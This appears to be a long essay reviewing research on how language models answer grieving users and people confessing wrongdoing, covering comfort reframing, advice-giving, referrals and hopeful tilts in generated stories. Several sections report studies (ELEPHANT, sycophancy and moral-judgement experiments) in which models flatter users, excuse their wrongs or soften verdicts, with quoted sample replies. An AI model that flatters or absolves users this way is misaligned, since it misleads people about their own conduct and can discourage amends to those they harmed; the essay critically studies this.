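A reply can be dismissive without being hopeful, so the table doesn't show how often the model tried to make a loss look better than it was. Almajed and ALdayel's other set of labels, for how each reply reframed the trouble, comes closer to showing this. Their chart gives each reframing as a percentage of the whole study, so comparing the groups takes some arithmetic. Of the model's replies to severe concerns, about 1 percent said the trouble would pass, about 6 percent presented it as a chance to grow, 12 percent pointed to a bright side and 2 percent encouraged gratitude. Together these hopeful reframings make up about 21 percent of the model's replies, compared with about 20 percent of people's.

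The model told more than half of the posters with mild concerns that their trouble was temporary. Almajed and ALdayel write in their discussion that the model relied heavily on this reassurance at both levels of severity, but their chart and appendix both show that the model offered it much less often when the concern was severe.

This is evidence against the idea that models console by reflex. A model that did would promise grieving people that their pain will pass about as often as it promises this to people with dating trouble. The model may have made the promise more often about dating trouble because such trouble usually does pass, but then its reassurance depended on the facts and was still not a reflex.

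Annotators found misplaced positivity in 49 percent of the model's replies to severe concerns, but found reframing of any kind in only about 22 percent. At least a quarter of the replies must therefore have shown misplaced positivity without reframing. Generic advice is the most likely explanation, since the definition of minimising includes it.

People and the model differed most clearly in how often they shared experiences of their own. About a third of the human replies to severe concerns described a similar experience, and almost none of the model's did. The model could not honestly have written something like "I lost my father too."

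It is doubtful how far these results apply to other chatbots. Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta released in 2024, has about a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), few enough to run on a phone. The study also gave people an advantage on the severe posts, because the researchers compared the model's single reply with the one that forum users had ranked highest among several human replies.

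The annotators found severe cases much harder to judge. Their agreement about misplaced positivity had a kappa of 0.88 for mild concerns and 0.31 for severe ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For the model's replies to severe concerns, kappa was 0.28. Random mistakes would tend to make a real difference between people and the model look smaller, so the true gap could be wider than 13 points. But if the annotators recognised the model's style and disliked it, their labels could have created a gap that wasn't there.

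The study also does not isolate grief. Almajed and ALdayel assigned severity by forum, so a post about exams counted as severe if it appeared on r/stress, while a post about a dying parent would have counted as mild if it appeared on r/advice. They give no separate results for r/grief, so the dismissive replies (15.4 percent) could have gone mostly to people with other problems, such as schoolwork.

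### What bereaved people say helped them

For *Social support for the bereaved* (1986), Darrin Lehman, John Ellard and Camille Wortman interviewed people who had lost a spouse or a child in a car crash about which kinds of support had helped. The interviewees often named contact with others who had been through a similar loss and the chance to express their feelings. Advice and encouragement to recover were common examples of unhelpful support. The interviewees also complained about forced cheerfulness and about people who claimed to know how they felt.

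By this standard, silver linings, generic tips and a certain kind of empathy are all mistakes. Brown University's *New study* (2025) describes research in which peer counsellors instructed GPT, Claude and Llama models to use techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, then held counselling chats with them. Three clinical psychologists then reviewed simulated chats based on real counselling sessions. The resulting list of ethical risks includes one-size-fits-all recommendations and "deceptive empathy", the use of phrases such as "I understand" to create a false sense of connection. The research wasn't about grief, and the university doesn't say how often these problems occurred, but a mourner who dislikes hearing "I know how you feel" from a neighbour has even more reason to dislike it from a chatbot.

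Lehman and colleagues also asked people who had not suffered such a loss what they would do for someone who had. Their answers were close to what the bereaved had found helpful. Apparently many people know in theory what to say but say something else when facing a person in pain.

In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 people to support a chat partner, played by a language model, who had a problem such as a job loss or a death in the family. The participants wrote 16,975 messages, and the researchers classed 22 percent of them as misattuned, meaning that the writer gave unsolicited advice, dismissed the partner's feelings or turned the conversation to themselves. One example was "You just need to move on".

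That figure combines five scenarios, only one of which involved a death. It also includes messages that participants wrote after coaching, so untrained people may do somewhat worse. How empathic participants considered themselves had little to do with how empathically they wrote. The habit of giving advice was fairly easy to change, though. Feedback from an AI coach reduced it by a little over half a standard deviation compared with no coaching, and two videos totaling 92 seconds reduced it about as much.

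People therefore set a modest standard, which chatbots exceed in some respects. Kumar and colleagues cite several studies in which raters who did not know the source judged models' replies more empathic than the average person's. They also cite evidence that people feel less heard once they learn a message came from an AI. Someone who opens ChatGPT after a funeral already knows its replies come from an AI, so the blind ratings probably overstate how much those replies would comfort them. Better wording also will not supply what Lehman's interviewees valued in other bereaved people.

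### Advice, questions and referrals in newer models

Evidence on the larger models of 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns advice. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, scored 49 models on short conversations about emotional trouble, with grief as one of seven subjects. GPT-5.5 played the person in distress, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each conversation from 1 to 10 on nine qualities. The leading models had their lowest average, 8.28, on knowing when not to give advice, and averaged 9.60 on safety.

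OpenAI's GPT-5 was especially quick to give advice. It scored 2.44 points lower on holding back advice than its predecessor, GPT-4.1, and gave unsolicited advice nearly twice as often. Its average over all nine qualities fell by only 0.32, so anyone looking only at the overall score would have missed the change. A later version, GPT-5.4, reversed most of the decline.

When Huang and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to reflect and validate, and to advise only if asked, its restraint score rose by 3.46 points and passed GPT-4.1's usual level. The rise was about half as large, but still substantial, when two other models judged the replies. A mourner who wants GPT-5 to listen may therefore get a better reply by asking it to, though someone in the first week of grief shouldn't have to instruct a chatbot.

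It is much less certain that these scores reflect what helps people, because Huang and colleagues did not have human raters score the same conversations. They did apply their scoring to 65 older support conversations between people, in which those seeking help had rated the intensity of their distress before and after. The correlation between the judge's overall score and the fall in distress was 0.06, which is close to zero. This is a weak test because it relies on a small sample of self-ratings, but it gives no reason to assume that a high-scoring reply leaves a grieving person feeling better.

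The judge did not reward a model merely for withholding advice, and seemed to treat a hasty referral as another way of leaving the subject. In one check, Huang and colleagues built a chatbot that answered every message by saying it was not qualified to help and naming a crisis line. It scored 2.0 out of 10 for restraint, about the same as a chatbot they had built to push advice.

A question can be unwelcome too. A woman who has just written about a miscarriage may want a chatbot to acknowledge the loss and ask nothing of her. But many people welcome a question. Lehman's interviewees valued the chance to talk, and in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, questions that encouraged the other person to say more counted in the writer's favour. So not every question is an attempt to escape from grief.

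Advice can be a way of avoiding someone's grief, which is easiest to see when the person has no decision to make. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots' advice, includes a message from a teacher who can no longer physically do the job and is about to retire after 34 years. The teacher writes, "I don't know who I am without a classroom full of kids." The benchmark fails replies that recommend activities connected with education, because they treat the grief as a gap in the teacher's schedule. It also fails replies that put "premature optimism" in place of the grief. A reply that suggested volunteer tutoring and called retirement a new chapter would fail for both reasons.

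Hopeful language still appears in replies to grieving users. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) includes a long conversation between a grieving user and an ordinary, unmodified model. The model calls seeking help "a brave and important step towards healing and recovery". When the user mentions taking a moment to reflect on the grief, the reply begins, "It's wonderful that you're taking the time", then acknowledges that grief can be messy and can bring anger and guilt. The conversation received 5 out of 5 at both points, but these scores are weak evidence of quality because the comparison was with a model that the researchers had altered to behave badly, whose replies consisted largely of silence and remarks about being a mountain. The opening of the reply is close to the encouragement of recovery that Lehman's interviewees had found unhelpful.

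The studies do not show whether newer models have replaced silver linings with advice, questions and referrals, because nobody has counted all of these in the same conversations across several generations of models. Huang and colleagues did not score hopefulness. They did score whether validation was specific or a platitude, and most of the leading models scored above 9 out of 10. That suggests newer models rarely use stock phrases, unless the judge model rates those phrases highly. There may also have been few silver linings to replace. Llama 3.2 1B seldom offered them to people with severe concerns, and its main fault was probably already generic advice.

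### Recommendations three weeks after a death

When a user asks what to do instead of only describing a loss, a recommendation answers the question. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) examined what 41 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5, recommend in such cases. The researchers wrote 19 short case descriptions, most of them about psychiatric disorders, and gave each one to the models in three versions, worded as if by a clinician, a relative and the person affected. As a control, they included a case of ordinary bereavement three weeks after the death of a spouse, since such a person probably needs no treatment.

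When simply asked what they would recommend for someone whose husband or wife had died three weeks earlier, the models named an average of 5.0 interventions, compared with 11.8 across all cases. For another control, a period of stress that did not amount to a disorder, they named 1.6. The researchers counted any book, helpline or support organisation recommended by name, so the bereavement figure does not cover only clinical interventions, but five suggestions are still a lot for someone so recently bereaved.

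The models recommended supportive psychotherapy in 54 percent of their answers to the open question and a direct question about therapy combined. When Flathers and colleagues had 29 of the models rate the options from −3 to +3, supportive therapy averaged +2.8 and no therapy +1.8. The models therefore rated it quite acceptable for a new widow or widower to have no therapist, but rated supportive therapy higher.

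They were more careful about treatment for grief that has become a disorder. Complicated grief therapy appeared in 6 percent of answers to the open question. Across that question and the one about therapy, 246 answers mentioned it, and 211 of those either suggested it only for grief that persisted or said it was not needed yet. This is sensible, because the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses does not allow a diagnosis of prolonged grief disorder in an adult until a year after the death.

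Whether the models recommended an app depended heavily on the wording of the question. When asked if they would recommend any apps, they nearly always named one, and the meditation app Calm appeared in 84 percent of answers. When the question was open, Calm appeared in about 1 percent.

Across the whole audit, the models advised consulting a professional in 95 percent of answers to relatives and to people describing themselves. That figure covers all 19 cases, including schizophrenia and anorexia, so the rate for bereavement alone could be lower. A referral can also be the right response, and the chatbot in Sentio's study failed suicidal users by seldom naming a specific resource.

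Flathers and colleagues did not record the tone of the answers, so their results don't distinguish a reply that properly acknowledged the death before listing a support group and a helpline from one that put the same list under a cheerful paragraph about healing. They also sent single messages directly to the models, without the added instructions, memory and safety features of consumer products, so ChatGPT or Gemini might respond differently to the same widow.

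### Mourners who find something good in a loss

Many bereaved people find some good in what happened to them. For *Making sense of loss and benefiting from the experience* (1998), Christopher Davis, Susan Nolen-Hoeksema and Judith Larson interviewed people before a family member died of a terminal illness and several times in the year and a half afterward. Most said they had found something positive, such as personal growth or becoming closer to their family. At 13 and 18 months after the death, those who reported such a benefit tended to be coping better.

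This makes a blanket rule against hopeful replies hard to defend. A chatbot that answered every mention of growth with a reminder of how terrible the death was would be correcting people about their own lives. It would also undermine their sense of growth, which seems to go along with recovery.

The study gives much less support to a chatbot that proposes the benefit itself. The people Davis and colleagues interviewed had found these benefits for themselves, whereas Lehman's interviewees were describing what others had urged on them. The link between benefits and coping was also strongest more than a year after the death, and a person who writes to a chatbot in the first few weeks may have found nothing good in the death and may resent the suggestion that they should. The kind of death could matter too. A family that has nursed someone through a long illness has had time to prepare and may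 treasure memories of that time, while a parent whose child died in a crash has had no such time.

It is also unclear whether finding a benefit in a death helps people cope. Mourners who find one on their own tend to recover, but optimism could explain part of this link, since people who were more optimistic before the death were more likely to report a benefit afterwards. People who are already recovering may also find it easier to see some good in what happened. If these explanations are right, a chatbot would not bring about the same recovery by suggesting a benefit.

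## Reassurance for people who describe their own wrongdoing

Some people who write to an assistant after a death are confessing as well as grieving. Suppose a man writes that his father rang him four times on the last weekend of his life. The man knew his father was dying, but they had quarrelled about money, so he watched the phone ring and didn't pick up. He later told his sister that his battery had been flat.

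An absolving reply might tell him that he couldn't have known, that his father knew he was loved, and that he should be gentle with himself. But he did know, and nobody can say what his father thought while the phone rang. A condemning reply might call him a selfish son who abandoned his father, which also goes beyond the facts because it judges his whole character by one weekend.

An assistant could instead name the wrong and keep the reply focused on it: "You knew he was dying and you let it ring. That was wrong, and you can't have that conversation now. Your sister still believes your battery was flat." This reply uses only what the man wrote. It doesn't excuse him or say what kind of person he is, and its last sentence mentions the one thing he could still put right.

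Most of the research on how assistants answer such people uses much milder wrongs, such as quarrels between partners, relatives and flatmates.

### How often assistants excuse the user

On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and other users vote. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts by people the forum had found at fault. GPT-4o judged whether each reply validated the user's feelings, whether it hedged instead of giving clear guidance, and whether it accepted the user's framing of the situation. It judged the forum's top-voted comments the same way so the researchers could subtract the human rate from each model's.

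On average, the models validated feelings 50 percentage points more often than people did, hedged 57 points more often and accepted the user's framing 34 points more often. One user had pretended to be unemployed throughout a two-year relationship. GPT-4o replied that this user was not at fault and seemed to have "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship, which makes the deception sound like an honest attempt to learn about it.

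Cheng and colleagues also tested whether models clear whoever is telling the story. They took 1,591 posts in which the forum had cleared the poster, had GPT-4o retell each one from the other person's point of view, and asked the models for a one-word verdict on both versions. The models cleared both people in 48 percent of the conflicts, but the rate varied widely from model to model.

| Model | Validates feelings, compared with people | Accepts the user's framing, compared with people | Clears both sides of a conflict |
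|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −1 point | −21 points | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | +45 points | +26 points | 15% |
| GPT-5 | +45 points | +41 points | 22% |
| GPT-4o | +76 points | +34 points | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +43 points | +40 points | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | +58 points | +35 points | 68% |
| Average of all 11 | +50 points | +34 points | 48% |

Claude and DeepSeek validated users' feelings about equally often, but DeepSeek cleared both sides of wrongdoing more than four times as often, so validation doesn't reliably predict whether a model will excuse someone. *FIGS* (2026) criticises ELEPHANT for counting warmth as sycophancy. In one experiment, replies written to score as low as possible on all three of ELEPHANT's measures counted as non-sycophantic, but most of them failed a separate check for appropriate validation. Under ELEPHANT, a reply to the son that began "Of course you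 keep thinking about those calls" could count against a model even if it then said he had done wrong.

The test of both sides is better evidence of excusing, though it has a weakness too. The models could answer only that the speaker was or wasn't at fault, so the only way to indicate that nobody was much to blame was to clear both people. The habit may also not be permanent. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang's student project auditing the benchmark, found less excusing in DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering.

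Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, used a more direct measure, counting only replies that explicitly approved of what the user had done. On 2,000 posts that the forum had condemned, 11 models gave explicit approval in an average of 51 percent of cases. The human rate was zero because the researchers had selected posts on which the forum agreed. Some of the forum's verdicts may have been harsh, but the researchers reached the same conclusion using the judgements of paid online workers instead.

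A newer study avoids this problem by comparing each model with itself. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, asked seven models to comment on "the narrator" of 200 posts from the forum, then sent the same posts as ordinary messages from a user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld its judgement from the user in 27.7 percent of the cases where it had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. The figure was 40.6 percent for GPT-5 and 46.3 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude never faulted a user whom it had not faulted as a narrator, and Llama did so in only 4 percent of cases.

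In one of their examples, which is much graver than a family quarrel, a juror recognised the defendant as someone who had been "a huge jerk" at college, told nobody, and pushed the other jurors toward a conviction. The defendant is now serving 18 years. A model asked about the juror as a third party called the juror's actions highly unethical and potentially illegal, but when the juror was the user, the reply was that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial. That reply plainly softens the judgement, though it offers no consolation or hope.

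Some of this gap may come from the request rather than from who did wrong. Li and colleagues asked for an evaluation of the narrator, but sent the user's version with no instruction. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) suggests that this difference matters a great deal. In its experiment, four models put the narrator alone at fault in 38.2 percent of cases when told to choose a verdict, but in only 9.2 percent when given just the dilemma. Replies to the dilemma alone often consisted of sympathy and practical advice. The real drop is probably smaller, because the model that classified these replies found no verdict in many where human raters found one. Even so, an assistant may fail to tell people they did wrong partly because nobody has clearly asked it to judge.

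### Agreeable replies and the willingness to apologise

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments, with 2,405 people in total, on how an approving reply affects its reader. In two of them, participants imagined being someone the forum had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of that person's actions. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a model the researchers had set up to either approve or disapprove.

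Participants who received approval were more convinced that they were in the right. They were also less willing to apologise, take the initiative or change their behaviour, by 28 and 21 percent in the imagined conflicts and by 10 percent, or about half a point on a seven-point scale, in the real ones. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 50 percent of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those who had received disapproval.

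One of the experiments also varied the tone of the replies, making some warm and informal and others neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. An assistant could therefore probably speak kindly to the son without making him less likely to tell his sister the truth, as long as it did not also tell him he had done nothing wrong.

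The experiments do not show how much of the difference comes from approval. They had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Disapproval may therefore have made people more willing to apologise, rather than approval making them less willing. The wrongs were also minor. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the preprint of the same paper that they chose relatively low-stakes conflicts for the live chats to limit participants' distress. Someone who has done something terrible may be much harder to talk out of guilt than someone who has annoyed a flatmate.

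Participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, which is one reason researchers suspect that preference training is a cause of such replies. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examines this by scoring models on ELEPHANT's posts at successive stages of training.

### Siding with the user or easing the guilt

These studies may be measuring two different habits. A model might take the user's side in a dispute, or it might try to relieve the user's guilt. Someone who asks "I was right, wasn't I?" would get much the same reply either way. But if the user believes they did wrong, the model has to disagree with them to relieve their guilt.

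Cheng and colleagues count both habits as sycophancy. One of their examples is the reply "You did what's right for you" to a user who thinks they did something wrong. This makes sense if sycophancy means protecting a person's self-image, but it hides the difference between them. The same reply would probably not be sycophantic under the three conditions that Li, Barry and colleagues proposed, because it moves away from the user's stated view.

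The main experiment by van Nuenen and Sachdeva gives some evidence about guilt. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to make small changes to 2,939 posts from the forum, then collected verdicts from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. One change, adding an expression of guilt such as "I feel like I messed up here," altered 10.5 percent of the verdicts. That is only slightly more than the 8.3 percent that varied when the models judged an unchanged post repeatedly, so guilt had little effect on most verdicts.

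Besides expressions of guilt, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tried two other additions that put the narrator in a bad light, saying that friends disapproved or that the narrator had behaved this way before. Together, the three kinds of addition changed 1,931 verdicts from clearing the narrator to blaming them, and 601 from blaming to clearing. If the models had mainly tended to ease guilt, expressions of guilt should have made their verdicts more lenient, and there is no sign of that in the combined figures.

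Agreement with the user doesn't explain the results either, because narrators who insisted that they had done nothing wrong received slightly more blame. In one post, a man whose girlfriend got anxious from caffeine had questioned her decision to drink tea. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him. The models apparently treated remorse as a sign of honesty and self-defence as a reason for suspicion.

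However, these models chose a verdict from a list, and a model that judges strictly when asked for a label may still be lenient in conversation. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a conversation. They had one model play the poster from each of 100 forum posts, revealing the facts over several messages in a neutral, self-blaming or defensive style, while seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models replied as advisers.

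The poster's style barely affected the models' final verdicts but changed what they said before reaching them. The models praised the character of self-blaming posters more, and gave defensive posters more sympathy at the other person's expense. In 6 to 20 percent of self-blaming turns, depending on the model, the models disputed blame that the poster deserved, compared with 5 percent or less in the other styles. One small model told a poster who was at fault, "I don't want you to feel like you did something wrong."

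This is the best evidence that a user's guilt can itself prompt a model to reassure them, even when the model would still judge them at fault. But part of the contrast is unavoidable, because a model can't easily dispute self-blame that the user hasn't expressed. The models also leave deserved self-blame unchallenged in at least 80 percent of the self-blaming turns, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they reassure by reflex.

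Li and colleagues tested other feelings, though not guilt, by telling the models about the user's recent mood. On average, loneliness increased the rate of withheld judgements by 12.9 percentage points, distress by 10.3 and joy by 7.8. A tendency to soothe people in pain cannot explain the effect of joy, so only the difference of about five points between loneliness and joy looks like a response to suffering.

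Confessions by people who ask for a severe judgement would much better separate the habit of siding with the user from the habit of easing guilt. A researcher could write 100 accounts of real wrongs, each in two versions. In one, the writer feels guilty and asks for severity, as the son might by adding "Don't be kind to me. Tell me how bad this was." In the other, the writer feels fine and wants approval. If a model calls the act wrong in 80 replies to the guilty writers and 30 to the others, it is siding with the user, and if the numbers are reversed, it is easing guilt.

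The test should also include people who blame themselves for something that wasn't their fault, since a model that condemns everyone who asks to be condemned is no more accurate than one that absolves everyone. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) offers a suitable scale, which rates from 1 to 4 how strongly a reply supports blame the person has already expressed, including self-blame. Replies that extend the blame from the act to the person's character can receive the highest score. A reply that agreed with the son and called him selfish would score 4, while one that only called his silence wrong would score 2.

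Models will give some people who ask for harshness a gentle reply as a precaution against self-harm. The researcher could reduce this problem by leaving any sign of danger out of the accounts and having some writers ask only for an honest answer.

### What reassurance cannot settle

Reassurance can be accurate without addressing what troubles a person. In *Moral Luck* (1976), the British philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over and kills a child. Any bystander would regret the death, but the driver will feel something a bystander does not, because he killed the child. Williams called this agent-regret. The driver may want to do something for the family, even though he knows nothing could make up for the death.

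Williams thought that other people would be right to comfort the driver, but that we would have doubts about a driver who accepted the comfort too readily and soon felt no worse than a bystander. We can therefore tell the driver that he wasn't at fault, which is true and which he may badly need to hear, but agent-regret is a reason not to add that he has nothing to feel bad about.

A driver who knew for certain that he had done everything right might still want to write to the child's parents, and few people would think he was confused about the facts. His case counts against the sceptical view that the driver's special regret is really a fear that he was careless, and should disappear once he is sure he wasn't, though some drivers probably do have this fear.

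Philosophers use the term "moral remainder" for what a person still owes after the question of blame is settled. Suppose a woman breaks a promise to meet a friend because she stopped to help an injured stranger. She did the right thing, but she still owes her friend an explanation, and possibly some help with whatever the friend had to do alone. Williams argued in *Ethical Consistency* (1965) that when two obligations conflict, the one a person doesn't act on does not vanish.

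If people can still owe something after acting well, they can certainly still owe something after acting badly. The son owed his father an answer and can no longer give one. An assistant might tell him that his father would have forgiven him, and might be right, but it cannot forgive him on his father's behalf. He also owes his sister the truth. If a reassuring reply makes him feel that the matter is closed, he may be less likely to tell her.

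### Guilt that is out of proportion

This argument can make guilt seem more reliable than it is. If the son wrote "I as good as killed him," an assistant should tell him that his father was already dying and that answering the phone would not have saved him. This would console him without being comfort reframing, because the facts support it. People often blame themselves for what they could see only in hindsight, as the owner of the pet in *Claude's Constitution* may be doing. Agreeing with such guilt would misrepresent what happened as much as absolving the son of ignoring the calls would.

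Harsh self-judgement can also get in the way of making amends. June Tangney, Jeff Stuewig and Debra Mashek distinguish guilt about what one has done from shame about who one is in *Moral Emotions and Moral Behavior* (2007), a review of psychological research. Guilt tends to go with apology and repair, and shame with hiding, denial and anger at others. The condemning reply to the son encourages shame because it is about what kind of son he is, while telling him that it was wrong to let the phone ring concerns only what he did.

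There is some evidence that forgiving themselves helps people do better. Michael Wohl, Timothy Pychyl and Shannon Bennett (2010), in *I forgive myself, now I can study*, followed students through two exams. Among those who had put off studying for the first, the ones who forgave themselves procrastinated less before the second. But procrastination mainly harms the procrastinator, so these students were not forgiving themselves for wronging someone else.

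Relieving people's guilt can make them less willing to make amends to those they have harmed. Andrew Hafenbrack, Matthew LaPalme and Isabelle Solal (2022), in *Mindfulness meditation reduces guilt and prosocial reparation*, found that a short breathing exercise reduced both guilt and willingness to make amends. People were more willing to make amends after a meditation that directed kind thoughts toward others than after the breathing exercise. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that their chatbot's approving replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view.

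Forgiving oneself is therefore different from being excused. The psychologists Lydia Woodyatt and Michael Wenzel distinguish genuine self-forgiveness, in which a person accepts responsibility and works through what they did, from a false kind, in which the person plays down the wrong. An assistant that tells the son he couldn't have known encourages the false kind. It could support the genuine kind by accepting his account of the four calls and helping him work out what to say to his sister.

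## Stories and revised essays: does the tilt appear when nobody needs comforting?

A model that reassures the son about his father's calls may be responding to his distress. When a user asks for a short story or a tidier essay, there is no such distress to respond to. If models turn dark material toward hope in these tasks too, the user's distress can't fully explain why they do it.

Writing tasks are an imperfect control, since a model may have learned to supply happy endings because many readers like them. A hopeful ending to an invented story also can't misrepresent anything, because the author decides whether a missing child comes home. A cheerful story is therefore not comfort reframing in itself, but it is evidence of a tilt when people who start from the same situation write darker ones.

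### Film plots and friendly characters

Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, made this comparison with film plots. They collected 819 synopses of recent English-language films from Wikipedia, leaving out famous films that GPT-4 might have memorised. They gave GPT-4 each film's genre, with a reworded title and opening situation, and asked it to write its own synopsis. Annotators who had studied English or had experience analysing stories sorted 440 of the synopses by story arc, which is how the main character's fortunes change over the story.

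A gradual fall, in which life starts well and gets steadily worse, made up 14.6 percent of the human plots and 1.3 percent of GPT-4's. A fall followed by a recovery and a second fall made up 9.3 percent of the human plots and 1.7 percent of GPT-4's. Gradual rises were more common in GPT-4's plots, at 13.0 percent compared with 4.4 percent of the human plots. In more than half of GPT-4's plots, the main character got into trouble and then got out of it. That arc was also the most common among the human film plots, but GPT-4 used it more often.

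The difference in mood was also largest in the second half of the plots, which fits the complaint about hopeful endings. But to measure mood, Tian and colleagues asked GPT-4 for three adjectives describing the main character's feelings in each sentence, then looked up how positive those adjectives were. The assessment of GPT-4's stories therefore depended partly on GPT-4's own output. The arcs are better evidence because people judged them.

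These results are dated, since they come from a June 2023 version of GPT-4. They also describe what GPT-4 wrote by default. Tian and colleagues found that stories were roughly 45 percent more diverse when the prompt made a model reason about story arcs than when it was a plain request, so some of the sameness came from the request.

*Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (Nonaka and Perry, 2025) found a similar tilt in four later models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each model wrote about 250 science fiction stories. A program then linked any two characters who appeared in the same short passage, and marked the link as positive or negative according to the tone of the passages they shared. On average, about 83 percent of the links were positive in GPT-4o's stories, 62 to 69 percent in the other models' stories,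 and about 47 percent in the human stories.

The program measured how cheerful the scenes were in which characters met, so these percentages are less informative about friendship than they seem. It would give a negative link to two sisters who meet only at funerals and a positive one to two enemies who meet only at parties. It also ignored how the stories ended.

The human stories also came from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly out-of-copyright works, so part of the gap may be due to differences between older and newer science fiction. Nonaka and Perry dropped stories with fewer than ten characters or very few links between them, which removed about a third of the human stories and hardly any of the models'. The gap between 47 and 83 percent is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but the gap between 47 and 62 percent is less certain.

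### Stories before and after post-training

The base models that developers start from do not write like this. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied four successive versions of OLMo, an open 32-billion-parameter model, from the base model to the finished assistant. The researchers cut off 3,023 short stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from a self-publishing website, each at four points. Each version of OLMo wrote the rest five times, and the researchers could then compare its continuations with the original text.

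A classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into categories, labeled each sentence with its main emotion. The table gives the results for the *New Yorker* stories.

| Main emotion of the sentence | Human authors | Base model | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger, annoyance, disapproval or disgust | 20.0% | 46.7% | 7.7% |
| Surprise, curiosity, confusion or realisation | 21.0% | 32.5% | 13.0% |
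| Fear or nervousness | 8.0% | 2.1% | 10.3% |
| Sadness, grief, disappointment or remorse | 8.6% | 2.0% | 10.9% |
| Love, joy, gratitude and other warm feelings | 6.4% | 1.5% | 5.6% |
| Other, including optimism and relief | 7.3% | 2.0% | 7.5% |
| Neutral | 28.7% | 13.2% | 45.1% |

The finished assistant's stories contain slightly more sadness and slightly less warmth than the human ones, the opposite of what we would expect if post-training had mainly taught OLMo to console. Neutral sentences are much more common, and surprised and angry ones much less common, so on this measure the assistant's writing is calm but not especially cheerful.

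The base model's figures are harder to interpret. Its sentences averaged about 41 words, compared with about 15 for the finished assistant, and a longer sentence is more likely to contain something emotional. The base model also received only the story so far, while the later versions received an instruction to continue the story to its conclusion. The human authors' sentences averaged about 16 words, so sentence length can't explain why the finished assistant's stories were so much calmer than theirs.

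The size of the gap depends on which human stories are used for comparison. The combined share of angry and surprised sentences was about 20 percentage points higher in the *New Yorker* stories than in the assistant's continuations, but only 6 or 7 points higher in the workshop and self-published stories. Much of the apparent suppression of emotion could therefore be the difference between a literary magazine's stories and amateur fiction.

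OLMo may also be an extreme case. Li and colleagues ran the same test on three other models, made by Alibaba, Meta and Google, before and after post-training. On the *New Yorker* stories, the share of angry and surprised sentences fell steeply in all three, but only to between 33 and 39 percent. Post-training therefore brought these models much closer to the human figure of 41 percent.

These results do not rule out hopeful endings. The finished assistant's continuations averaged 43 sentences, so a single consoling last line would make up only about 2 percent of the text. The classifier would also often have missed that line, because it recognised fewer than half of the optimistic sentences in a test. A story can be flat for forty sentences and still end with a reconciliation, so these results and those of Tian and colleagues could both hold for the same story.

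### War and migration in invented stories

Stories about real groups come closer to the grave subjects in the complaint. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, asked GPT-4o mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries, specifying only the nationality and a length of 1,500 words. The most frequent word in the 11,800 stories is "heart", and the stories overwhelmingly share one plot. Someone lives in or returns to a small town, finds that its people have lost touch with their traditions, and resolves this by organising a festival or other community event.

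Rettberg and Wigers conclude that the model sanitises real conflicts. For most countries, this is a criticism of the subjects of the model's stories, since the prompt didn't mention any conflict. A Norwegian story about a village festival is dull and resembles the American one, but it doesn't soften anything.

The Palestinian stories are a better test because conflict does appear in them. Almost all of them include olive trees as symbols of community and heritage, and the word "stand" is far more common than in other countries' stories. The Norwegian stories mostly use it to say where someone is standing, while characters in the Palestinian stories stand together, stand firm and stand tall, and meet the conflict with strength and solidarity.

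This resembles the "resilience" that the Los Angeles group found in chatbots' accounts of the Holocaust. But steadfastness, called *sumud*, is also an old theme in Palestinian literature, and Palestinian poets have long written about olive trees. To judge whether GPT-4o mini made the subject more hopeful than Palestinian writers do, we would need to know how often their stories end in solidarity, and how often in exile or a death that nobody makes sense of. Rettberg and Wigers didn't collect human stories, so they can't make that comparison. They did find that the model's range was narrow, with little new after the first ten stories from a country.

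*Is AI a Social Storyteller?* (Torsa Ghosal and two colleagues, *Narrative*, 2026), a study of stories about noncitizens, gives more direct evidence that models leave out suffering. According to *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026), a survey of research on models and narrative, the study found that ChatGPT and Gemini default to a "hero's journey", a plot in which a person leaves home, passes through trials and comes out stronger. The stories favoured economic success and positive feeling, and played down trauma, irregular immigration status and the experiences of immigrants who aren't white.

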